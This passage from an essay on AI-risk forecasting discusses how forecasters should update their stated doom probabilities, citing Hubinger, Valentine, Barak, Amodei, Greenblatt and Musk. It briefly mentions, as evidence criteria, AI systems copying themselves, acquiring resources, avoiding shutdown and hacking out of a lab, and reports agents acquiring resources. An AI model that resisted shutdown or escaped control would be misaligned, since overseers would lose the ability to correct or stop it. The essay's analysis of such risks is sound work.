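No head of a frontier lab appears to have said in advance what evidence would count against a probability they stated. Doing so helps because nearly any event can seem to confirm what someone already believed. Among lab researchers, Hubinger came closest. He had separate probabilities for three dangers and lowered one of them when evidence on that danger arrived.

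The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate were more explicit. They said their estimate would rise about tenfold if it were found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Part of this has arguably happened, because OpenAI's agents acquired resources. But Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of agents that were repeatedly wiped out and restarted, which suggests that they hadn't learned to avoid shutdown. A sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate, but by less than tenfold.

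Someone who expects next year's news to make her more worried should already be more worried, so a possible rise in her estimate must be offset by a possible fall. Because the sceptics gave the finding only a 1 percent chance, its absence should lower their estimate from 0.1 to about 0.09 percent, too small a change to notice.

This is also why steadily rising alarm can be a bad sign. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising. He suggested in June 2025 that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still felt basically the same in 2028.

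He admitted that he couldn't define "basically" very well. The test isn't due yet, but it already looks unlikely to reassure anybody. In June 2025 no AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem or hacked its way out of a lab. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast also points to 2027, the year in the title of its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, so that date at least hasn't kept moving later. Yann LeCun's request for a hint of a design smarter than a house cat was also a kind of test, but he and his critics would probably disagree about whether anyone has passed it.

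### When it is reasonable not to move

An estimate can stay the same even when the forecaster's views have changed, because good and bad news can cancel out. In the last row of the earlier table of invented figures, superintelligence becomes twice as likely within ten years but half as dangerous, so the risk stays at 10 percent.

The record up to early 2026 gives this some support. In March 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable. He thought the improvement wasn't enough to match the higher stakes, so he considered the news slightly bad overall. Someone slightly more impressed by the progress on alignment could reasonably have left their estimate unchanged.

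Earlier evidence may also have been too weak to change the estimates much. Amodei now says that studying alignment in the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, a sensible person could have watched those models for a year and kept nearly the same estimate, whether the models behaved well or badly. But he calls the current models an almost endless source of insight, so weak evidence no longer justifies leaving an estimate unchanged.

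Estimates can also change because people behave differently. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments had the will to coordinate and developers invested heavily in safety. He says the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer. A forecaster who saw alarming incidents in July and heard lab leaders call for a slowdown in September could have raised her estimate and then lowered it.

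Someone who says the good and bad news cancelled out should be able to name the news on each side and say roughly how much each piece moved them. Amodei could probably do this, since he has written at length about both the progress and the failures. Musk has kept his estimate at 10 to 20 percent since March 2024 without explaining why later evidence hasn't changed it, most likely because he borrowed the range from Hinton and never worked out a number of his own to revise.
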